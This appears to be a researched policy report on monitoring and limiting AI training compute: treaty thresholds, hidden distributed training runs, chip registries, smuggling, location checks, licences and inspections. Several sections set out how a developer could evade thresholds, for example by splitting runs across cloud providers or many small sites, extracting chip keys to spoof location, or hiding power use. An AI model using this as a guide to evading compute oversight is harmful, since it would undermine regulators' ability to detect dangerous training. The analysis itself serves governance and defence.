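The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. It would also ban further training of existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval, but none would have been illegal.

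To enforce this, countries would register and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines is over 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together over a network.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Rule proposed in 2024 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^20 | more than 10^20 | more than 1.6 × 10^16 |
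| Link speed | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second | over 25 gigabits per second, or either of the other two tests |
| One site only? | yes | no | no |
| Owner's duty | report the cluster | report every quarter | register it and accept monitoring |

The order's size limit is more than 6,000 times the treaty's. A single GB200 rack is about ten times the treaty's limit. Each participant's equipment in the Covenant-72B run was also slightly over that limit, since eight B200 GPUs equal about 18 H100s.

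Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by calculating how long an unmonitored cluster would need to break the rules. At 8 bits per number and half its theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 H100s does about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The link speed follows the same reasoning, since 25 gigabits per second is faster than almost any connection outside a data center. They call all these numbers best guesses.

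### Splitting a run to stay below a limit

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. US law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split a sum to avoid this report, for example by depositing $27,000 as three payments of $9,000. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, use "compute structuring" to mean splitting or modifying an AI workload to avoid regulation. The purpose matters in both cases, so Google and Microsoft are not structuring when they spread their work over many sites to get enough electricity.

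The parts of a training run have to keep exchanging results, so for a long time slow links made it impractical to split a run across separate groups of chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, warned that low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo break some of the assumptions behind AI policy, because separate groups of chips can now do the work of a single group.

A developer could structure a training run by using rented machines. If it divided a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among 20 cloud companies, each company would see only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues think this would be hard to detect unless the companies share information. They also think work on checking customers' identities and monitoring workloads is moving too slowly.

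Seferis and Fist are more optimistic because of what cloud companies can realistically observe. *Governing Through the Cloud* supports part of their case, concluding that these companies already have enough non-confidential information to work out whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing the job takes. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But accuracy falls when a job spans several companies, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers trying to fool them.

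### Rahman's model of a hidden run

Cloud records don't help if the developer owns the machines, as in Rahman's simulation of many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections. Most of the simulation's assumptions make training harder for the developer. Each site has to stay within the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the 100-megabit links have a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the government is looking for the sites with satellite images, power records and inspections. Training can last up to 740 days.

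The time limit comes from a formula for how long a run is worth continuing before a later one, with better chips and methods and more money, would overtake it:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

Rahman assumes the treaty would slow these to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. As continuous growth rates, they are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493. The limit is therefore 1 ÷ 0.493, or about two years. At today's rates, it would be about four and a half months.

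The model then estimates how much of the computation is useful:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the number of operations that the sites put into training. C_local is the number that a single ordinary cluster would need to do the same job. The efficiency, η, is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it has four parts:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **η_H** is the loss from synchronising only every *H* steps. Rahman uses η_H = 1 − α log₁₀(*H*), where α gets smaller as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps gives 1 − 0.05 × 1.7 ≈ 0.91.
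- **η_comp** is the loss from compressing the updates. It is 0.99 for 150-fold compression, a figure that Rahman took from the results of Covenant-72B.
- **η_rep** is the loss from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the largest loss in most runs.
- **η_act** is the loss from compressing the data that pass between layers, if a model is too large for one site and several sites share it. Otherwise it is 1.

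A second fraction, χ, adjusts for the size of the model. For a given amount of computation, there is a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text, and small sites can't reach it because they can't hold a large enough model. Multiplying C_local by χ gives the computation that a well-planned run in one cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

| Threshold | Sites | η | χ | Equivalent well-planned run | Hardware cost |
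|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The costs cover chips, servers and cluster equipment, but not electricity, buildings or staff. Increasing the computation tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, multiplies the cost by more than 120.

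### How far to trust the costs

The lowest figure is the most reliable because it barely depends on new training methods. By the treaty's figures, a single permitted cluster could almost reach the ban's threshold in two years, so two could pass it.

The other two figures probably understate what it would cost to evade the European and Californian laws today. They are based on a two-year run, which makes sense only if a treaty has slowed progress everywhere else. To finish in four and a half months, a developer would need at least five times as much hardware. Rahman writes that the set-ups would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but the cheapest ones only just exceed them after two years. Neither law requires owners to register clusters, so a developer willing to break those laws would gain little from staying under a 16-chip limit that exists only in a draft treaty.

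The calculation for 10^26 is the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The adjustment for model size comes from runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^26. More cautious assumptions about compression between layers cut the equivalent computation for a run on 2,000 sites by about half. Rahman concludes that distributed training can pass the thresholds, but treats the exact values as very uncertain beyond 10^26.

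Covenant-72B was one real test of Rahman's simulation. Its GPUs spent little time waiting for data, as the simulation predicted, and its updates were much smaller than Rahman had assumed. But it used only 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

Training text may be a more serious obstacle than the paper suggests. Rahman acknowledges that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The paper's figures imply even more. The 10^26 run uses about 2.54 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 180 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, that is 2.54 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 180 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens, or 16 times as many as DeepSeek v3 used. The developer would have to repeat much of the text, and the paper's model doesn't account for the resulting loss of quality.

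Slow links also greatly reduce useful computation at this size. At their rated speed, 4,706 sites could do about 9.5 × 10^27 operations in 740 days. The model counts less than 3% of that, compared with about 40% for the 34-site run, presumably because the chips at the 4,706 sites spend most of their time waiting for data.

### Limiting bandwidth or watching traffic

Slower connections would make a hidden run much more expensive. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs $13 million if each site has a connection of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10.

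Rahman nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a better connection, and there are too many broadband customers to check. A cap low enough to matter would therefore have to apply to everyone. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so a 10-megabit limit would disrupt ordinary life to stop a few developers. A state could also exempt its own secret project.

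Monitoring traffic would be less disruptive, but Rahman expects it to find very little. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so internet providers would have to judge it by its volume and destination. A site in a 10^25 run needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary household connection can carry. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one connection in 10,000 would produce 10,000 false leads among 100 million households, too many for investigators looking for 34 sites.

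Barnett is slightly more open to the idea and lists monitoring by internet providers as one possible response. But Barnett admits that skilled developers might defeat it. Rahman also calls for more research before ruling it out entirely. Traffic records might be more useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular building than for searching a whole country.

### Adding a memory limit

The treaty originally measured clusters only by computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. More memory lets each site train a larger model, which avoids some of the losses in χ.

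Rahman proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cluster that exceeded either limit would need registration. This would cut the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer avoiding registration would have to accept a worse model or divide a larger one among several sites, which slows training and creates more places where someone might notice it.

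MIRI has added the limit to the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the limit "nearly doubles the cost" of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper gives the same increase in sites but estimates that a 10^25 run would cost only about 50% more, or roughly $15 million on top of $31 million.

The memory limit would not affect the other two results. Each site in the cheapest set-ups for 10^24 and 10^26 already has exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so both would still be possible at the same price. To stop the two-site run, the treaty would also have to lower its limit on computing speed. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision, but Barnett warns that smaller limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

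Rahman expects the memory limit to inconvenience few other people, since a typical server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. But eight of the newer GPUs used in a GB200 rack have about 1,500 gigabytes in total, so a laboratory that bought a single server of that generation would have to register it.

### Large purchases are still visible

Kryś and colleagues warn about compute structuring, but they also argue that computing power still matters. Low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips, but don't reduce the number they need. The largest companies can adopt any method that works well, and they will still have far more chips than anyone else. Export controls on chips therefore remain useful even if link speeds matter less.

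Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer that governments could follow the chip purchases of the few companies able to train a frontier model, however many buildings those companies use. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power, and sharing that information could reveal a customer who had split a job among several of them. Heim and Pilz also argue that linking many small sites would require large, visible fibre projects, but this argument is weaker against Rahman's scenario, in which the sites use ordinary internet connections.

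The lower the threshold, the harder the purchases are to notice. The run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 75,000 H100-equivalents, and Rahman agrees that a private company in a market economy could hardly spend billions of dollars on AI hardware unnoticed. The 10^25 run needs 544, which an ordinary cloud company might buy in one order. The 10^24 run needs only 32, less than a fifth of the capacity of one GB200 rack. To find purchases that small, a government would need a record of individual chips and some power to inspect the places where they end up.

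## Measures for tracking chips and limiting how they are joined

No government seems to keep a complete record of advanced AI chips and their owners. Export controls apply mainly when a chip crosses a border, and it may change hands several times afterwards. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to track chips after a sale, check what their owners do with them, and limit how many can work together.

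In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 such measures. The ones a treaty would need most, such as counting the operations inside each chip, were the least developed.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, inspections of buildings, refusing service to a cloud customer |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software |
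| Needs research | Licences built into chips, proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | Limits on fast links, built into chips |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's large AI projects, defined as those using thousands of chips for months. It describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on network links, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to reveal a violation by itself. If each independently missed half of all violations, the six together would miss 1.6% (0.5^6). But they expect that cheats could get round the three technical layers until research improves them. The other three, which rely mainly on people, would together miss 12.5% (0.5^3) on the same assumption.

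### Evidence of smuggling

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report. The charges are only allegations, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

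At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 of them, slightly more than Rahman's hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 80,000 would be 4% or 5% of that year's chips. Ansari quotes an earlier judgement that smuggling was "relatively small and insignificant". That could still be right as a share of output, but this many chips could train a frontier model.

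### Chip registries

A registry would give every advanced chip a number and record each owner and address until the chip is destroyed. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would register clusters, while Baker and colleagues want a chain of custody for the chips. Such tracking is practical because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips this advanced.

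A printed serial number is weak evidence of a chip's identity, since a smuggler could copy it onto a broken chip and sell the working one. A better identifier might use the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip's circuits respond differently. Ansari notes that this method needs more research before anyone can rely on it.

A registry also requires someone to count the chips, but inspectors can save time by checking a random sample. This is a good way to catch one large diversion, but it can easily miss chips removed a few at a time. If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips were missing, a sample of 100 would reveal at least one missing chip 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). If only ten chips were missing, the chance would be about 10%.

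Chips already sold are harder to register. Baker and colleagues think owners could perhaps declare many of them late, and inspectors could check the declarations. Owners who want to hide chips would not take part, but customs records might expose some of them. Ansari cites research that used ordinary trade data to find countries that restricted chips pass through on their way elsewhere.

### Finding a chip from its reply time

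A server can test how far away a chip is by sending it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The number has to be new each time, so that nobody can record the answer in advance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit:

greatest distance = reply time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the signed reply arrives 1 millisecond after the server sends its request, the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A careful verifier bases this limit on the full speed of light, because a smuggler might use radio or hollow-core fibre. If the signal were known to travel through ordinary glass fibre, where it covers only 200 kilometres in a millisecond, the limit would be 100 kilometres.

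Delays on real networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so they enlarge the circle in which it could be. In NVIDIA's two-site test, a message and its reply took 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, which are about 1,000 kilometres apart. From that time alone, a verifier in Chicago could conclude only that the other machine was within 3,150 kilometres, which is true but not very useful.

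The verifier can remove some of the delay by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, because a busy switch holds up some messages more than others. Repetition can't remove the delay caused by a long cable route or by the time the chip needs to sign. Suppose a chip is 20 kilometres from the server, the fibre between them is 30 kilometres long, and signing takes 1 millisecond. The reply takes 1.3 milliseconds, so the circle has a radius of 195 kilometres.

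Whether that is good enough depends on how far the server is from the nearest forbidden territory. If the distance is 1,500 kilometres, any reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there. If it is 30 kilometres, the reply has to arrive within 0.2 milliseconds, and signing alone might take longer. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

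Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. H100s already contain secure hardware that could sign the replies, so a software update might add the test to chips already sold.

A relay can't cheat the test, because it only adds delay. But an attacker who extracted the chip's key could cheat it by putting a copy of the key in a cheap computer near the server and using the real chip anywhere. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and the lack of a response then proves nothing. The most sensitive clusters wouldn't respond either, since RAND and the SL5 Task Force want them completely cut off from the internet. Their owners would have to accept inspections instead.

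### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect smuggled chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals, with location signals the toughest.

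The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Sputnik reports that three companies that develop location tracking wrote to Congress in support of the bill and said they would benefit from it.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it. But Foster's account fits NVIDIA's later announcement, on November 30, that smaller cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits.

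*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman has no legal experience, but the objections are based on the bill's text. The bill allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" without requiring short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips before a visit or bring them back for one. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose its requirement. The requirement would cover chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, which seems to leave out chips already abroad until they move or change hands.

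By December, leaders in Congress had agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks had added it to the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt from the new equipment controls, according to the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

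Negotiators released the combined text on December 8 with all three bills in it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site. Both chambers still had to vote on December 9, so none of the three was law yet. They will probably pass, since Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. The US government currently licenses NVIDIA's sales of its older H200 chips to China case by case, but NVIDIA has stopped selling them under those licences.

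### Customer checks and remote access

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one in another country over the internet. Location checks can't detect this, because the chip is where its owner says it is. To detect it, the cloud company has to find out who is using the chip.

Under a customer-check rule, the cloud provider would confirm a customer's identity, its real owners and the purpose of the work, much as banks do. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to also count each customer's chip-hours and warn the provider when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

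A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone exporting or transferring covered chips needs a licence if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

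"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

A cluster of 750 H100s has the capacity of between four and five GB200 racks. At 40% of its rated speed, it would take nearly 13 months to do 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. A company that rented slightly fewer H100s could still train a fairly large model, but not one near the frontier.

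The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. This avoids the gap that the 2023 executive order left for multi-site clusters. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, then join them with DiLoCo. The customer's software might not make those sites "linked". As with other compute structuring, the providers would probably miss the arrangement unless they shared information.

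The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as much closer scrutiny of sales to outside data centers. Companies already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. At the same time, the bureau formally removed most of its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including an export classification for model weights. American export policy has therefore moved toward controlling chips and access to them rather than model weights.

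China proposed its own export controls in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving computing clusters. The draft would control the deployment of listed models abroad, but foreigners could still access Chinese models through websites and apps. The US rule does almost the reverse by restricting foreigners' use of chips that never enter their country.

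### Licences that expire

Export controls would be easier to enforce if a smuggled chip stopped working. In one design, each chip contains a circuit that checks a digital licence signed by a regulator. The licence might last for a fixed time or permit a fixed number of operations. With an allowance of 10^21 operations, an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need a new licence after 29 days. Staff could load the licence from a drive, so the method could also work in a cluster without internet access.

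RAND researchers have proposed that an unlicensed GPU fall back to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar idea in processors it sells with features that customers can pay to unlock. Petrie, whom Ansari also cites, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs, so that an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

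Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. An attacker who owns the chip can disturb its voltage just as it checks a licence, or measure its power use to find a secret key. The alternative is one well-protected security processor in a sealed case. This is easier to defend, but a single flaw defeats it, and all the chip's data would have to pass through it, which would slow the chip by an unknown amount.

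No working version of either design exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough of the world's chips have the technology. If chipmakers started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034. Older chips would keep working without licences, and better training methods would let developers train more capable models on them every year.

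### Fixed sets of chips

Another proposal would let chips calculate at full speed but limit how many can work closely together. A group of chips would receive permission, at the factory or on installation, to exchange data with each other over fast links, while links to any other chip would be slow. RAND researchers call this a "fixed set". The Bureau of Industry and Security has asked for comments on a similar limit of one gigabyte per second (8 gigabits per second) outside the approved group. That is a hundredth of the speed between GPUs in different Blackwell racks.

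The limit would badly slow ordinary training. Suppose the fixed set is a rack of 72 GPUs and the model is DeepSeek v3. Together the GPUs could send 72 gigabytes per second to other racks, so sending a full gradient of 2.7 terabytes would take about 38 seconds. If the GPUs take five seconds to compute each update, they would spend most of their time waiting for the transfer.

With DiLoCo, the racks would exchange results only every 500 steps, or about every 40 minutes. An exchange taking 38 seconds one way, or 76 seconds both ways, would add only a few percent to the training time. If regulators made the limit 100 times lower, SparseLoCo's 146-fold compression would more than offset the reduction. A limit low enough to stop these methods would also hinder ordinary work, such as loading a model's weights.

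Ansari therefore rates the on-chip version as speculative and cites Ramiah and colleagues' warning that its long-term usefulness is "increasingly questionable". Nobody seems to have published a limit that would stop frontier training and still allow scientific computing. The approved groups could also be very large, since Google already joins 9,600 chips in one scale-up network.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could instead focus more on the links inside a server and on how quickly GPUs can read their memory. Low-communication training doesn't reduce the need for these links or for fast memory, so controls on them would be harder to avoid than limits on links between racks.

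### Network taps and power meters

Inspectors could also monitor what a cluster does, using a tap on a network link that copies the data passing between chips. The owner would declare which model it had trained, and with what code and data. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the traffic matched the copy.

Suitable taps don't exist yet. Much of the most useful traffic stays inside the rack. Baker and colleagues say that reading all of it would require changes to network hardware that manufacturers keep secret or build into the same package as the chip. Taps farther away are easier to install but miss more traffic. Encryption is another obstacle, because NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks can encrypt traffic between GPUs. The owner would have to give inspectors a key, which would weaken the protection against everyone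 else.

Power meters are simpler, and inspectors could add them to existing racks. They measure how heavily the chips are used, but not exactly what the chips calculate. If an estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s were off by 5%, the owner could hide the use of 5,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Baker and colleagues consider such methods most suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing would not be dangerous.

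Precise monitoring might need millions of devices, with a sensor or tap for every chip. Research is still on a much smaller scale. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for security processors of the kind that would sit beside an AI chip.

### Whistleblowers and short-notice inspections

Large secret projects need many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%. A government could choose loyal staff and watch them, so the real chance might be much lower.

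To support whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards, accepting anonymous reports and letting employees see part of what their employer has declared. Regular meetings between employees and inspectors would also help, because an employer could not easily tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. None of this needs new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use.

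AI may weaken this layer by doing work that people now do. Baker and colleagues consider training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations. A cheater could remove that behaviour, but would need at least one person to do it, and that person might reveal it.

Inspecting buildings is also technically feasible today. Inspections work best at short notice. If inspectors come on a known date each year, an owner can use hidden chips the rest of the time. If each day has a 1% chance of a visit, an owner who hides something for 100 days has a 63% chance of being inspected during that time. Inspectors can also leave cameras and seals behind and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear sites.

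Inspectors first need to know where to go, and Baker and colleagues warn that they would struggle to find well-hidden data centers, such as underwater ones, or training runs spread over many small clusters. Rahman points out that even after finding a small site, a regulator might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. Rahman recommends tracing money as well as chips. Rewarding informants could also help, because a run with many sites needs more people to maintain them.

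### Who would control the controls

Every measure that gives an inspector information about a cluster could also give it to a competitor, a thief or an oppressive government. A registry records who owns valuable chips and where they are. A network tap may capture gradients or complete weights, so it would be a prime target for spies. Baker and colleagues would have both countries examine the devices and let inspectors receive as little as a yes or no. They would also limit the checks to projects with thousands of chips. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect many more people, including some university laboratories.

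Location checks are less intrusive, since a signed reply reveals how far away the chip is but not what it is doing. They become much more dangerous if the chip shuts down whenever it can't prove where it is. An attacker could then stop a cluster by blocking the replies, and a broken cable could do the same. Expiring licences have a similar problem, because anyone who stopped the renewals could disable lawful chips. A thief with the signing key could also keep smuggled chips running. Governments could avoid these risks by using location only as a reason to investigate.

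Remote shutdown also gives great power to the country that controls the licences. Most advanced chips come from American designs, so other countries would depend on American permission to keep their AI running. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a member's reactors.

One proposed answer is to require approval from a group of governments. If five governments must all agree to renew licences, any one of them can stop everyone's chips, and if all five must agree to withdraw a licence, any one can protect a licence holder that cheats. A majority vote prevents a single government from doing either, but leaves the minority dependent on its rivals. Ansari knows of no detailed design for such a system.

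A powerful state's laboratories could open a chip, study its circuits and disable the controls, but they would have to repeat at least part of this work on every chip, which is impractical for thousands of them. Ansari therefore argues that the protections need only make tampering expensive for companies and detectable when states do it, so that an inspector who opened a sample of chips would find the damage. Sabotage at the factory is more serious, because one secret change to the design could affect every chip.

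China could also avoid foreign controls by making its own chips. Estimates of how far behind its manufacturers are vary widely. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own production. Chinese chips would lack the controls built into American ones unless China agreed to add them. Whistleblowers, power meters and inspections could still provide checks on hardware from any country, though most would need the host government's consent.
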